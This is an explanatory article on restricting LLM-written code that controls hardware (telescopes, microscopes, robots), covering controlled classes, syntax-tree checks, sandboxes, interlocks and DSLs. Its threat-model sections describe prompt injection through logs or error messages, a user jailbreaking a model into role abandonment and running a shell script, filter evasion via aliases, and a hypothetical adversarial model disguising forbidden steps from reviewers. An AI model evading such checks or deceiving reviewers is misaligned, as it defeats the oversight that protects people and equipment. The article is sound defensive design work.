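# Restricting Model-Written Code to a Controlled Hardware Interface

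## Why model-written code needs a boundary before it reaches hardware

Large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants, can write computer programs, and engineers use them to write short programs that move robots and run laboratory instruments. In *Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2022), an early example from Google, a user typed a command in plain English and a model wrote a few lines of Python that used the robot's camera to look for an object and set the robot's velocity accordingly. By 2026 models were writing control programs for trapped ions and preparing the tips of scanning tunnelling microscopes.

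A model can also run an instrument without writing a program. In a tool call, it picks a function from a fixed list and fills in the arguments, and other software runs the function. Kitchin (2025), in *The Evolving Role of Programming and LLMs*, judged tool calls easier to audit but too rigid for some problems, since the model can do only what somebody has already written a function for. A program can loop, branch, wait and calculate, so it can handle cases that nobody foresaw. This flexibility also makes it dangerous, because by default a Python program can do whatever the user account running it can do. On a laboratory computer, that usually includes deleting files, reaching the network and sending any command to the attached machines.

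### One request and two programs

Suppose the owner of a computer-controlled telescope types this request:

> If the galaxy M101 is above 30 degrees, point at it and take 50 exposures of 300 seconds, shifting the aim slightly after every 5; stop if it sinks below 30 degrees.

It is lightly reworded from a prototype that a programmer describes in the blog post *Integrating AI with Robotics Systems to Impact the World*. The degrees measure height above the horizon, and trees and thick air spoil pictures taken too close to it. The small shift, which astronomers call dithering, puts each star on different pixels so that the camera's faulty pixels average out. The exposures alone last four hours and ten minutes, and the galaxy moves across the sky during that time, so a single check at the start is not enough.

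A model with only Python and access to the computer's ports might write code like this illustrative example, where `m101_altitude()` stands for a calculation of M101's altitude from the place and time.

```python
import serial, subprocess, time

mount = serial.Serial("/dev/ttyUSB0", 9600)        # open the mount's port

if m101_altitude() > 30:
    mount.write(b":Sr14:03:13#:Sd+54*21:00#:MS#")  # set target, start turning
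    for n in range(50):
        if m101_altitude() < 30:
            break
        subprocess.run(["camera", "--seconds", "300", f"/data/{n}.fits"])
        if (n + 1) % 5 == 0:
            mount.write(b":Mn#")                   # start moving north
            time.sleep(0.5)
            mount.write(b":Qn#")                   # stop moving north
```

The program uses raw system functions, which directly access the operating system, the file system, the network or a device driver. For example, `serial.Serial` opens a hardware port, and `subprocess.run` starts another program. Even though the program's logic is right, several things can go wrong. The command that starts the turn returns immediately, so the first exposure begins while the telescope is still moving. If the program stops during the half second between "start moving north" and "stop moving north", the motor keeps running. The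 computer assigns port names by the order in which it numbers devices, so after a restart the same name may refer to the focusing motor. On the second night, the new pictures overwrite those from the first.

With a controlled class the same request looks like this:

```python
if telescope.altitude("M101") > 30:
    telescope.point_at("M101")
    for n in range(50):
        if telescope.altitude("M101") < 30:
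            break
        telescope.save(telescope.expose(seconds=300))
        if (n + 1) % 5 == 0:
            telescope.dither()
```

A Python class groups functions, called methods, with the data they share. A controlled class is one that the system's designers write, and its methods are the only approved way for model-written code to operate the hardware. The designers can handle the awkward details once, inside these methods. For example, `point_at` can wait until the mount is still, `dither` can include both the start and the stop, `save` can choose an unused file name, and `expose` can reject an absurd duration. *EAA* (2026) describes model-driven agents for characterizing materials, with similar checks inside the functions that operate the instruments. If a motor position is out of range, the function raises an error and the model revises its call.

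Much can still go wrong with the second program. If it omits `telescope.save`, the telescope works for four hours and saves nothing. The model in the prototype made this mistake on its first attempt, and the programmer caught it when reading the code. Neither the request nor the class covers rain or sunrise. The program checks the altitude once per exposure, and an object can sink by as much as 1.25 degrees in 300 seconds, so the last picture may end below the limit. The owner also never specified whether "stop" means at once or after the current exposure.

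The second program is still Python. The class gives the model a better way to reach the hardware but doesn't block other ways, so the model could add `import subprocess` on the next line. An instruction in the prompt makes this less likely but doesn't prevent it. The model in the prototype sometimes tried to import libraries despite being instructed not to, so the class needs a separate enforcement mechanism to serve as a boundary.

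A person could read every program before it runs, and *EAA* by default requires human approval for tools that execute Python or shell commands. Kitchin also recommends inspection, but notes that the user may lack the expertise, that review delays the work until the user is available, and that a long program or hundreds of calls may be too much to read. Most designers therefore want automated checks whether or not a person reviews the code.

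### The parts of a boundary

A primitive is one operation that an interface offers. `point_at` is a high-level primitive because it carries out a whole step of the task, while "turn this axis by 200 motor steps" is a low-level one. In *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave their models four kinds of call: Get reads a setting, Set writes one, Ramp changes one in steps from one value to another, and Act triggers a named action. The human operator declares in advance which settings and actions these calls may use.

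A set of primitives with rules for combining them begins to look like a language. *Domain Specific Languages* (Fowler and Parsons, 2010) defines a domain-specific language (DSL) as a small language that deals with one aspect of a software system. An external DSL has its own grammar, and software parses it separately from any general-purpose language. The book's example is CSS, which sets the appearance of web pages. An internal DSL is a library inside an ordinary language, with methods that read almost like sentences from the field. The telescope class is close to an internal DSL. Course notes for the University of Mississippi's *CSci 658*, which follow Fowler, describe the boundary of the concept as fuzzy and add that a DSL should have only the features its field needs.

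Internal and external DSLs differ greatly in safety. Code in an internal DSL runs within a language such as Python or Java and can use the rest of that language unless another mechanism blocks it. In an external DSL for the telescope, a program cannot delete a file if the language has no command for deletion. This guarantee depends on the interpreter, the software that carries out each command, and on what those commands trigger.

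When the model writes in an ordinary programming language, the designers need a way to screen out unacceptable programs. They can use a denylist, which permits everything it does not name, or an allowlist, which blocks everything it does not name. A denylist containing `os.system`, `subprocess` and `eval` would catch the camera command in the first telescope program, but it would miss `serial.Serial`, through which that program can send the mount any command. An allowlist containing only the `telescope` methods would block both. It would also reject a harmless import of a statistics library until somebody added the library to the list.

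A program can apply such a list through a syntax-tree check. The checker parses the code into its abstract syntax tree (AST), a structured outline with a node for each import, call, loop and assignment, and rejects the code before any of it runs if it finds a forbidden construct. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses this sort of check as the first of two automatic stages in front of a trapped-ion experiment at Duke University. The check is limited because it examines the code's structure, and code with a quite different structure can often have the same effect.

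A sandbox is an isolated process, container or virtual machine that limits what running code can reach, however the code is written. *EAA* can run its riskier tools in a container, which keeps them away from the host computer's files and can restrict their network access. But a program that controls a telescope must be able to reach it, so the designers have to give the sandboxed code a connection to the telescope, and the sandbox does not check the commands sent over that connection. The programmer behind the telescope prototype had a related problem. OpenAI's hosted sandbox was no use to him because the equipment was connected to his own computer.

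An interlock is a rule that a device or its controller enforces to stop an unsafe action, regardless of who or what ordered it. For example, a limit switch can cut a telescope's motor before the tube strikes its pier, whether the command came from a faulty program, a careless astronomer or the manufacturer's own software. But an interlock only protects against the dangers its designers built it to detect, and a limit switch can't detect that the pictures are not being saved.

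### What the boundary has to withstand

Whether a set of these parts is good enough depends on the threat model, the stated assumption about what the boundary must withstand. Four threat models recur in this field, each generally more demanding than the one before.

The mildest risk is honest mistakes, where the model misreads the request, confuses units or makes something up. Kitchin asked a model for code to control a test instrument, a small coloured lamp with a light sensor, without giving it the documentation, and it invented a class with a method called `set_green`. This did no damage because Python stops with an error when a program calls a method that does not exist, but an invented command sent down a raw port may be a real command with another meaning. *Autonomous Microscopy Experiments through Large Language Model Agents* (2025) reports that models operating an atomic force microscope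 sometimes departed from their instructions. Those were earlier models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but newer ones also make mistakes. In 2026, an agent that Cheng and colleagues were training on their microscope used a ramp to set the strength of a procedure that shakes the tip against the sample. Each shake lasted far longer than the agent had planned, and the operator had to correct the agent.

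The second case is planted instructions, where the user and the model still mean well but text written by somebody else steers the model. An error message, a laboratory log or a note in a star catalogue could contain a line telling the model to switch off the altitude limit. The attacker usually has to write that line without seeing how the model responds to it. Wang and colleagues designed their system for these first two cases, in which an agent without malice may still issue unsafe commands because of faulty reasoning or hostile text. Its protections therefore do not depend on the agent's cooperation.

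Malicious users have more power because they can rephrase a request until something works and, in some systems, edit the code themselves. Kitchin got a 2024 model to abandon its role as a laboratory assistant and recommend an imaginary instrument by telling it to in the user's message. He also got it to produce code that wrote a shell script to disk and ran it. The script only printed a line of text, but it had all the permissions of the person running it, and Kitchin points out that such a script could collect access keys and send them elsewhere. The telescope prototype's programmer worried more about users than about the model, whose code he never saw endanger the equipment. People seldom set out to wreck their own telescope, so the threat is more serious when users rent time on someone else's and have less to lose.

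The hardest case is a model that works against the boundary, for whatever reason. It writes every program, can try again after each refusal, and can make a forbidden step look like routine work to a human reviewer. Wang and colleagues assumed such an adversary solely to find the limits of their protection, and they do not claim it would hold against a determined attacker.

A boundary that is sufficient for one of these cases may fail for the next, because the kinds of error differ. Honest mistakes occur more or less at random, so a check with a few obscure gaps will still stop most of them. A model is unlikely to assemble the name of a forbidden function out of fragments by accident, but an attacker looks for gaps like that. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, ordinary calibration code always called devices directly by name, while every evasion that the filter approved used some indirection,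 such as an alias or an unusual import. A check that is reliable in daily use could therefore still be easy for an attacker to bypass. Many later disputes about whether a design is safe arise because one side has accidental errors in mind and the other has deliberate attacks.

### Three places for the boundary

Some designers keep an ordinary language such as Python and draw the boundary at the controlled class, using syntax-tree checks and a sandbox to enforce it. The telescope prototype takes this approach. Others, including Joshi (2026) in *DSLs Enable Reliable Use of LLMs*, give the model a smaller language that can express only the actions of the field, so that software can check a program against the language's rules before anything runs. Wang and colleagues let the model write any control code and put the boundary at the device, where a program may run only if the operations it would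 perform on the hardware stay within set limits or a person approves them.

These positions differ on three questions. The first is whether model-written code can bypass the class, meaning produce an effect by a route that avoids the interface's checks. The second is how much harm a program can do using only permitted calls. That depends on its effect surface, the term *LLMs Need a Smaller Executable World* (2026) uses for everything outside the program that its calls can change, directly or indirectly. For example, if `telescope.save` writes into a folder that another program watches, the effect surface includes whatever that program does in response. The third question is how much capability a narrow interface removes. If the class has no method for tracking a comet, the model can't track one, even if it interprets the request correctly.

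## A controlled class inside an ordinary programming language

The main argument for putting the boundary at a class is that the designers have little to build. An observing program needs loops, conditions, variables, arithmetic and delays, which Python already has. In *Integrating AI with Robotics Systems to Impact the World*, the programmer considered inventing a small language for his telescope. Commands to take a photo, focus and point at an object would have been easy to define. But any serious use would also have needed loops and branches, and he would have had to design those himself and write an interpreter. With a class, he only had to write the telescope commands.

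Models also write Python well because their training data contains many Python tutorials, documentation and public code. A language invented for one telescope is absent from that data, so the designers would have to explain it in the prompt. The designers still control the hardware when the model writes Python. The model's code calls `point_at`, but people wrote the code that turns the motors, and when they fix a fault in it, the fix applies to every later program. They can even replace the mount with another make without changing the programs.

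Liang and colleagues measured part of this advantage in a simulation where a robot arm handled ten coloured blocks and ten bowls. They compared model-written code with plans that a model wrote in plain English and with CLIPort, a neural network trained on 30,000 demonstrations. On multi-step tasks with unfamiliar instructions and objects, code succeeded in 80% of trials, English plans in 64% and CLIPort in none. The English planner could not attempt geometric tasks, such as placing blocks in a diagonal line, because they need exact coordinates. Code succeeded in 62% of trials on these tasks when the instructions were unfamiliar. CLIPort beat code only on geometric tasks of the kind it had trained on, by 97% to 89%. These rates come from a 2022 model, but the reason for the gap, that a program can calculate a position, still holds.

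### Origins in robotics

Liang and colleagues also used an early form of enforcement. Their software rejected any program that contained an import statement, a name beginning with two underscores, or a call to `exec` or `eval`, which run text as code. It ran accepted programs with a dictionary of the functions they might need. The prompt did contain import statements, as a compact way to tell the model which functions exist. The dictionary was a weaker barrier than it looks, because Python adds built-in functions such as `open` to it unless the programmer replaces them.

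The model could extend this vocabulary. When a program called a function that did not exist, the software found the missing name in the syntax tree and prompted the model to write the function, then repeated the process for any missing functions inside the new one. On 37 robotics programming problems, this raised the largest model's pass rate from 81% to 95%. A class can therefore stay small and let the model build larger operations from the ones it has. Any hardware action in these new functions still ends in a call to a function the designers supplied.

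Some of the supplied functions were low-level, though, and left a lot to the model. In one example, a loop moves the robot to the right until its camera detects an apple. The loop has no time limit, so it never ends if there is no apple. No line after the loop sets the speed back to zero, so whether the robot stops when it detects an apple depends on how the speed function works. The model also chose the speed, and doubled it when the user asked for a similar movement "faster". Liang and colleagues acknowledged that their method assumes every instruction is feasible and that they could not tell in advance whether a response would be correct.

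Singh, Blukis and colleagues (2022), in *ProgPrompt*, gave the model an unfinished Python-like program to complete. Import statements at the top named the robot's actions, and a list named the objects in the room. They wrote that the imports "encourage" the model to use only available functions, but a prompt cannot enforce this. In a simulated household, GPT-3 completed 34% of tasks with this prompt and none with a prompt that gave its information in ordinary English. The simulator could execute 84% of the actions produced with the program prompt and 36% of those produced with the English one. These figures are averages over five runs on ten tasks.

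The *ProgPrompt* programs also checked conditions before acting. For example, the robot had to be close to the salmon before grabbing it, and if it wasn't, it had to find the salmon first. Success fell to 28% without these checks. But in the simulation, a language model judged whether each condition held from a text description of the scene, so the same kind of system wrote the program and checked it. On a real robot arm, Singh and colleagues left the checks out because the real world was too uncertain. There they gave the model a single action, which picked up one object and placed it on or in another, with collision avoidance built into the underlying software. In a controlled class, the checks belong inside the methods, so that they run even if the model's code omits them, and they should use the device's own sensors where possible.

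*ChatGPT for Robotics* (Vemprala, Bonatti and colleagues, 2023), from Microsoft, turned the idea into a general method. The designers write a library of high-level functions with descriptive names and list them in the prompt. For a drone, a function such as `move_to(x, y, z)` can include obstacle avoidance as well as motor commands. A user then reads the model's code or tries it in a simulator, and gives feedback until the code is good enough to run on the robot. The method relied on the prompt and the user, whom Vemprala and colleagues considered necessary to monitor the robot and intervene.

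Their example of good prompting shows how much a user has to notice. The prompt described a kitchen with a fridge, a bowl, a pan, oil and a stove, listed four functions, and asked for an omelette. The model called only those four functions and `print`, but it picked up eggs, which were not among the listed objects. It also passed the words "oil" and "bowl" to a function that it otherwise gave coordinates. The function's description contributed to the second mistake, since the input was named `object_name` but the function was described as moving the robot to XYZ coordinates.

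The survey *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) credits *Code as Policies* with establishing code as the interface between a model and a robot. One successor, Code-BT, turns model-written programs into behaviour trees, which robot programmers use to select the next action. Another survey, *Beyond NL2Code* (2026), identifies physical grounding as the central bottleneck, because code consists of discrete symbols while a robot has to deal with contact, calibration and chance. A controlled class lets the designers handle this difficulty in one place, though it cannot remove it.

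### The telescope prototype

Yan Wang, the programmer behind the telescope prototype, says in *About*, the introduction to his blog *Computing Life*, that he has a doctorate from Columbia University and about 20 years of experience in AI research and engineering. He published his post on the prototype around March 2024. He had found that AI made him much more productive but affected the world only when he used the code and documents it produced. He wanted to see what would happen if it could act directly, and chose astrophotography because computers already control the mount, camera and focuser.

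Yan Wang had four aims. He wanted to make harmful code unlikely, keep it from running if the model wrote it anyway, limit the damage if it did run, and prevent people from inserting malicious code of their own. His design combined these measures:

- A Python class held all the device operations, including looking up an object's altitude, pointing, taking photos and focusing. The prompt told the model to operate the equipment only through this class.
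- A syntax-tree check stopped any program that contained an import statement.
- A list restricted which functions a program could call. The import check cannot do this alone, because `open`, which reads and writes files, is built into Python and needs no import. Yan Wang mentions both allowlists and denylists as options, but says the finished prototype permitted only specified interfaces to the equipment, which suggests an allowlist.
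- A Docker container, a common kind of sandbox, gave each user a fresh environment, so one user's damage to the operating system would not affect the next.

People also reviewed the code by hand. The container does not protect the telescope, which cannot be replaced with a fresh copy. If one user leaves the tube pressed against its pier, it will still be there for the next user.

The model handled simple commands straight away, such as pointing at M101, staying there for five seconds and returning to the starting position. Its two faults were forgetting the save command and trying to import libraries. Yan Wang thought better prompts might fix both, but the syntax-tree check blocks the imports with or without better prompts.

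He aimed most of his restrictions at users rather than the model. He gives an example of code that could damage the equipment by turning the focuser in one direction until its motor burns out. None of his four measures would necessarily prevent this, because focusing is a permitted operation and a program can repeat it in a loop. The class would need its own limit on how far the focuser can travel.

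Yan Wang says the method isn't foolproof and might need a professional security audit. He does not report how many programs he tested or how often the model tried to import something. The post describes only his experience with his own telescope, so it cannot establish how often such a design fails. He recommends ordinary languages such as Python for similar systems.

### Designing the class, step by step

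The designers first choose the operations, based on what users need to do rather than everything the device can do. The test lamp that Kitchin built has four classes. The narrowest takes one input, the green level, and returns one reading, which is enough for a student who only wants to measure green light. The widest takes three inputs and returns ten readings. For the telescope, a `focus()` method that runs the whole focusing routine is safer than `move_focuser(steps)`, because the designers can build the travel limit into the routine.

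The example class below contains two of the telescope's operations and leaves out `altitude`, `dither` and `save`. It assumes that the manufacturer's software provides the `mount` and `camera` objects.

```python
import time

class Refused(Exception):
    """The telescope did not act. The message gives the reason."""

class Telescope:
    MIN_ALTITUDE = 15      # degrees above the horizon
    MAX_EXPOSURE = 600     # seconds, for one picture

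    def __init__(self, mount, camera, budget=18_000):
        self._mount, self._camera = mount, camera
        self._seconds_left = budget      # exposure time for one night
        self._target = None

    def point_at(self, name):
        self._check_altitude(name)
        self._target = None
        try:
            self._mount.start_turn(name)
            self._wait(self._mount.has_arrived, limit=120)
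            self._target = name
        except BaseException:
            self._mount.stop()
            raise

    def expose(self, seconds):
        if not 0 < seconds <= self.MAX_EXPOSURE:
            raise Refused(f"seconds={seconds}, but it must be above 0 and "
                          f"at most {self.MAX_EXPOSURE}.")
        if self._target is None or not self._mount.is_tracking():
            raise Refused("The telescope is not following an object. "
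                          "Call point_at first.")
        self._check_altitude(self._target, after=seconds)
        if seconds > self._seconds_left:
            raise Refused(f"Only {self._seconds_left} seconds of exposure "
                          "remain tonight. Stop and tell the owner.")
        self._seconds_left -= seconds
        try:
            self._camera.start(seconds)
            self._wait(self._camera.is_done, limit=seconds + 30)
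            return self._camera.read_picture()
        except BaseException:
            self._camera.abort()
            raise

    def _check_altitude(self, name, after=0):
        height = self.altitude(name, after)      # after = seconds from now
        if height < self.MIN_ALTITUDE:
            raise Refused(f"{name} would be at {height:.0f} degrees; the "
                          f"minimum is {self.MIN_ALTITUDE}. "
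                          "Choose a higher object.")

    def _wait(self, finished, limit):
        end = time.monotonic() + limit
        while not finished():
            if time.monotonic() > end:
                raise TimeoutError(f"The device did not finish in {limit} "
                                   "seconds. Ask the owner to check it.")
            time.sleep(0.1)
```

**Units and ranges.** The parameter is called `seconds` to make its unit clear. The limits of 15 degrees and 600 seconds are set by the telescope and its site, so they apply to every request. The 30 degrees in the M101 request is the owner's preference for that night, so it stays in the model's program. Range checks must also reject NaN ("not a number"), which a failed calculation can produce. Comparisons such as `<` and `>` are always false when one of the values is NaN, so a check that rejects values only when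 `seconds > 600` would accept it. Rejecting values when `not 0 < seconds <= 600` catches NaN as well.

Directions need the same care as units. In a trial of the microscopy agents in *EAA*, the agents' tools and the laboratory's own software plotted the vertical axis in opposite directions, so their images were upside down relative to each other. A method called `move_up` would be ambiguous on that instrument.

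Many commands are safe only when the device is in a particular state. `expose` queries the mount to check that it is tracking (following an object across the sky), because the class's own record may be out of date if somebody has moved the telescope by hand. It also calculates where the object will be when the exposure ends, because the telescope could start a long exposure above its minimum altitude and drop below it while tracking.

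**Cumulative use.** Limits on single calls don't restrict how many calls a program makes, so the class also keeps a nightly budget of exposure time, here 18,000 seconds (five hours). It subtracts each exposure's length before the exposure starts, so failed exposures count too. The software that runs the model's programs has to create the `Telescope` object and keep it from one program to the next, because a program that could create its own would start with a full budget.

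**Timeouts.** The mount's turning command returns immediately, so `_wait` checks every tenth of a second whether the turn is complete and stops checking after two minutes. If the manufacturer's software can hang on a status request, `_wait` may never reach that limit, so the designers need a separate timeout for the request. They also need one for the whole program, because model-written code can get stuck in a loop that never calls the class.

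**A safe state on failure.** If something goes wrong during a turn, `point_at` stops the motors before it reports the error. The right response to a failure depends on the device. Cutting power to a robot arm, for example, may make it drop what it is holding. The software that runs the program should also park the telescope when the program ends, including after a crash, because a mount left tracking will follow its object down towards the horizon. This Python code can't help if the computer loses power, so the mount also needs a timer in its controller or a limit switch.

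**Error messages.** A model can correct its program if it knows which value was wrong, what the limit is and what to try next. Wrong advice could be harmful, so the class uses two kinds of error. `Refused` means the action never started, and the model can safely change its call and try again. After a `TimeoutError`, nobody knows what position the hardware is in, and the message refers the model to the owner. A model-written program could catch this error and continue, so the designers can make the class reject every command after a timeout until a person resets it.

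The class should not include a method for raw commands, such as `send(command)`, even to support rare features, because it would let a program avoid all the other checks. A general `set_option(name, value)` may have the same problem, and so may a `save` method that accepts any file path. A return value can also give a program direct control of the camera, so `expose` returns the picture rather than the camera object.

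Because the class receives its `mount` and `camera` from outside, the designers can substitute simulated ones and run the same checks without risking the telescope. They can then test what happens if the mount never reaches its target or the camera fails halfway through an exposure.

### Instructions in the prompt and rules in the program

A good prompt makes correct programs more likely, but each rule that matters for safety still needs code to enforce it. After Kitchin's model invented a method for the lamp, he added the name of the real class and a two-line example of its use to the prompt. The model then wrote a working program that measured the lamp at five brightness levels and plotted the results. Vemprala and colleagues also found that incomplete function descriptions led their model to make up parameters.

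| Rule | What the prompt can contain | What the program can enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Use only the telescope class | An instruction not to import libraries | A syntax-tree check rejects imports and unlisted functions |
| Expose for at most 600 seconds | The limit, in the method's description | `expose` raises an error |
| Point before exposing | An example in the right order | `expose` checks that the mount is tracking |
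| Expose for at most five hours a night | The remaining budget | The class counts the seconds across programs |
| Save every picture | A reminder | `expose` saves each picture before it returns |

The approach in the last row would have prevented the mistake in Yan Wang's prototype. If `expose` always saves the picture, the model's code can't omit that step. The program can no longer discard a test exposure, but that matters much less than losing a night's photos.

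Import checks can also exclude useful code. Vemprala and colleagues asked ChatGPT to make a robot catch a basketball and allowed it to use OpenCV, an image-processing library. The program ChatGPT wrote began by importing OpenCV, so a ban on imports would have blocked it. To permit such programs, the designers would have to review the library's functions and supply the suitable ones themselves.

Python does little to protect the class from the program that uses it. The underscore in `_mount` only marks it as private by convention, so model-written code could still call `telescope._mount` directly or set `telescope.MAX_EXPOSURE = 9999`. A syntax-tree check can reject both, but it will miss some less obvious ways to do the same thing. Running the class in a separate process gives stronger protection, because the model's program can then only send it method names and arguments.

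### Microscopy agents at a beamline

*EAA* describes a current system with many of these features. The system's developers at Argonne National Laboratory tested it with GPT-5 on an X-ray microscope at the lab's Advanced Photon Source. The model mostly makes tool calls instead of writing whole programs, but the tools are Python classes that keep their state between calls, so their methods raise the same design questions. The system has range checks, human approval and containers, as well as rules about the order of operations.

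In one trial, the model had to focus the microscope by moving its zone plate, which focuses X-rays. It was supposed to scan a line across a thin feature, move the zone plate, take a new image and repeat the cycle. It tried eight positions between -200 and -192 millimetres and settled on -193.5. If the model departed from the set order, the software warned it but let it continue. This happened early in the trial, when the model repeated a scan because the first one was too blurred to show a peak. Repeating the scan was sensible, and a strict rule would have prevented it. The range checks on motor positions, however, are strict, because ignoring them could damage the instrument.

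The developers also took some decisions away from the model. Moving the zone plate shifts the image, and the model might not call a comparison tool, so the software automatically compared each new image with the previous one and reported the shift. The system also favours running tools one at a time, since control software for scientific instruments often can't handle overlapping requests.

In another trial, a user asked for three increasingly fine scans with at most 200 points in either direction. The model calculated that the two finest scans would exceed this limit and reduced their area. Part of the right side was missing from both of those images because of a hardware buffer fault. Input checks cannot detect this kind of failure, so the scanning method would have to compare the size of the returned image with the size it had requested.

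*EAA* shows that a model can do useful work through checked functions, but its three case studies include no attempt to get around the checks and no count of how often the checks stopped a bad command. The developers also tested four models on a simulated image tool, and all four made every one of the 40 expected calls. The task was to take four images at given positions, so the result gives little evidence of how models behave when a check blocks what they are trying to do.

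## A smaller language or a fixed schema

Designers can build a small language that has only the commands the telescope needs. If it has no command for opening a file or starting another program, they don't have to remember to write a rule against either. Designers who put a controlled class inside Python do need such rules, because they start with a language that can do almost anything and have to block the parts they don't want.

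A smaller language also allows earlier checks. A Python program makes its calls one after another, so the class can check an exposure only when the program requests it, and the telescope may have been working for hours before a problem appears. If the model writes a complete plan instead, software can check all of it before the first step runs.

### From the request to the telescope

The simplest kind of plan follows a fixed schema, which works like a form whose fields the designers chose. The model fills in the form and writes no code. A first attempt at the M101 request might look like this:

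```json
{
  "target": "M101",
  "start_above_degrees": 30,
  "exposures": 50,
  "exposure_seconds": 300,
  "dither_every": 5
}
```

The schema lists the permitted fields, the type of each value and often its range. For example, `exposures` might have to be a whole number from 1 to 500. A language with its own syntax instead has a grammar, which defines how its words and symbols can fit together. Software can enforce a schema or grammar while the model is writing. The model produces text in small pieces and assigns a probability to every possible next piece, so the software can rule out any piece that would break the rules. Scotti, Keim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Taming Large Language Models via Scripted Interactions* that this guarantees the structure of the output but not its soundness. For example, the model could still enter 3,000 seconds when the user asked for 300.

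A parser then turns the text into a data structure, and a validator checks whether the plan makes sense as a whole. The fifty exposures take 15,000 seconds in total. Suppose the sky will be dark for only 14,400 seconds, or four hours:

```python
needed = plan["exposures"] * plan["exposure_seconds"]      # 15,000
if needed > dark_seconds:                                  # 14,400
    fits = dark_seconds // plan["exposure_seconds"]        # 48
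    raise Refused(f"The plan needs {needed} seconds of darkness, but "
                  f"tonight has {dark_seconds}. Ask for {fits} exposures "
                  "or fewer.")
```

The validator rejects this plan while the telescope is still parked. The `Telescope` class can't do the same, because it checks each call separately. Each call is for 300 seconds, under the limit of 600, so it would accept all fifty, including the two that run into dawn. A fuller validator would also allow time for saving pictures and shifting the telescope's aim, and calculate M101's altitude throughout the night.

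A checker could also find the 50 in the Python version, because it appears in `range(50)`. But a Python program can also calculate its loop count or repeat until a reading changes, and no checker can work out in advance how long every such program will run.

Once the validator approves the plan, an interpreter carries it out. The interpreter is ordinary code and can contain almost the same loop as the model's Python program, but people wrote this loop once and tested it. The interpreter makes its device calls through the controlled class, which still needs its own checks because somebody may have moved the telescope since the validator approved the plan.

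The form above has no way to express "stop if it sinks below 30 degrees". Its `start_above_degrees` field applies only at the beginning, so the designers have to add another:

```json
"stop_if": {
  "altitude_below_degrees": 30,
  "current_exposure": "finish"
}
```

The format now includes a condition that the interpreter has to test repeatedly during the run, and an instruction for what to do with the exposure in progress. The owner's request didn't specify that instruction, and the Python program happened to let the exposure finish because it checked the altitude only between exposures. A required field makes the choice visible, so the owner can correct it. Allowing `"abort"` as well as `"finish"` makes more work for the designers, because the interpreter then has to check the altitude during each exposure and be able to interrupt the camera.

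This condition can only shorten the run, so the plan will never need more than 15,000 seconds of exposure and the validator's sum is still useful. A request to continue until there are 20 sharp pictures is harder, because clouds could make the run last all night. The designers could permit such a request only if the plan also sets a maximum number of exposures.

### Building the language with a model's help

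Somebody has to design this format and write the software behind it, which may be too much work for a small project. In *DSLs Enable Reliable Use of LLMs*, published in July 2026, the software engineer Unmesh Joshi describes a way to share the work with a model. In the first phase, the model helps a person design the language by suggesting alternatives and criticizing drafts. The person makes the decisions and tries each version on a real case, because many constraints become clear only during implementation. In the second phase, once the language is in place, the model translates English requests into it.

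Joshi's main example is Tickloom, his framework for building and testing systems in which several servers hold copies of the same data. One test covers an update lost because two servers' clocks disagree. Without the DSL, the test contains dozens of small decisions about timing and encoding, and a reviewer has to check every one. In the DSL, the test names the servers and clients, sets the clocks, and lists two writes and a read.

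The Tickloom DSL is internal to Java, and Joshi designed it so that the Java compiler rejects steps in the wrong order. Each call returns an object that offers only the calls that may come next, so a program that selects an action before choosing a client doesn't compile. In a telescope version, `expose` could exist only on the object that `point_at` returns. The compiler's error identifies the faulty step, so the model can repair the program without a person's help. Like any internal DSL, this catches mistakes but doesn't prevent a program from using the rest of Java.

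Joshi recommends keeping the DSL program, rather than the prompt, as the lasting record of what the user wanted. A telescope owner could then open last month's plan, change the target galaxy and run it again. He limits his claim to languages small enough to teach with a few examples, and warns that designing and maintaining one takes real effort.

That cost had put Yan Wang off when he built his telescope prototype. In *LLMs Need a Smaller Executable World*, written the same month in response to Joshi, he argues that AI has lowered it, because a model can help write the parser, the validator and the examples. A team can therefore build a language for a few similar tasks and decide later whether to keep it. He describes a DSL with an informal formula:

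> DSL ≈ domain API + composition rules + storable program representation

For the telescope, the domain API is the set of operations, such as `point_at` and `expose`. The composition rules determine how a plan may combine them, and the storable representation is the plan, which people can read, compare with earlier versions and run again. A team with a controlled class already has the API, so it is partway to a DSL. If the team's server also accepts a whole JSON plan with steps, dependencies and error handling, that plan is effectively a DSL program.

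Yan Wang suggests using a DSL for the overall plan and direct API calls for the individual operations. If a model sends its calls one at a time and the fourth fails, the first three have already changed the system and may be hard to undo, so a complete plan is better for tasks with many connected steps. But a complete plan would hinder the model when each step depends on the last result, as when it is trying to find out why the pictures are blurred.

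Both articles are engineering arguments without controlled comparisons. Joshi relies on his own projects, and Yan Wang notes that nobody has tested Tickloom's DSL against English, JSON and plain Java on the same tasks. He doesn't measure the saving in cost either. Yan Wang also warns that a model could misunderstand a task and repeat the mistake in both the program and its tests. The same could happen when a model writes a validator, so a person would need to review that too.

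### A microscope and a sputtering machine

*Schema-Bound LLM Control of Scientific Instrumentation through Model Context Protocol Skills* (dos Reis and Dravid, 2026) describes an interface for electron microscopes built at Northwestern University. It uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. The model can call 30 tools, each with a schema for its inputs. The schemas limit the tilt of the sample stage to between -80 and 80 degrees, for example, and exposures to between a thousandth of a second and 60 seconds. The MCP server checks each call before passing it to the microscope's software. In one test, a user told the model to tilt the stage to 95 degrees. The server rejected the call and returned the limit, and the model reported this to the user and suggested an angle within range.

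The paper describes this protection as "bounded execution at the tool boundary, not safety", and makes it the lowest of four levels:

- Level 1 is schema validation, which rejects malformed or out-of-range calls.
- Level 2 consists of hardware interlocks, such as limit switches on the stage.
- Level 3 is an operator's approval for high-risk operations.
- Level 4 covers the facility's policies and permissions, such as limits on instrument time.

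The software provides only level 1. If a particular sample holder would hit something at 60 degrees, a tilt of 70 would still pass the schema, and a limit switch would have to stop the movement. The part of the software that talks to the microscope also accepts commands from any program on the same computer, so the schema can't protect the microscope from a model that can run its own code on that computer.

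The system includes six "skills" for whole procedures, such as taking a series of images at different tilts. These are instructions to the model, which then makes the calls itself, so the server checks each call but never receives a complete plan to validate. Models can get the order of steps wrong, which a schema for single calls can't detect. All 120 tests of the software without a model passed, but a small model running locally passed 12 to 15 of 15 further tests, depending on the run, and failed because it sometimes reordered the steps. Five models each passed all 15 in another trial, which dos Reis and Dravid ran only once. They tested everything on a simulator and report their work on real microscopes separately. They also have a patent application pending on the wider framework.

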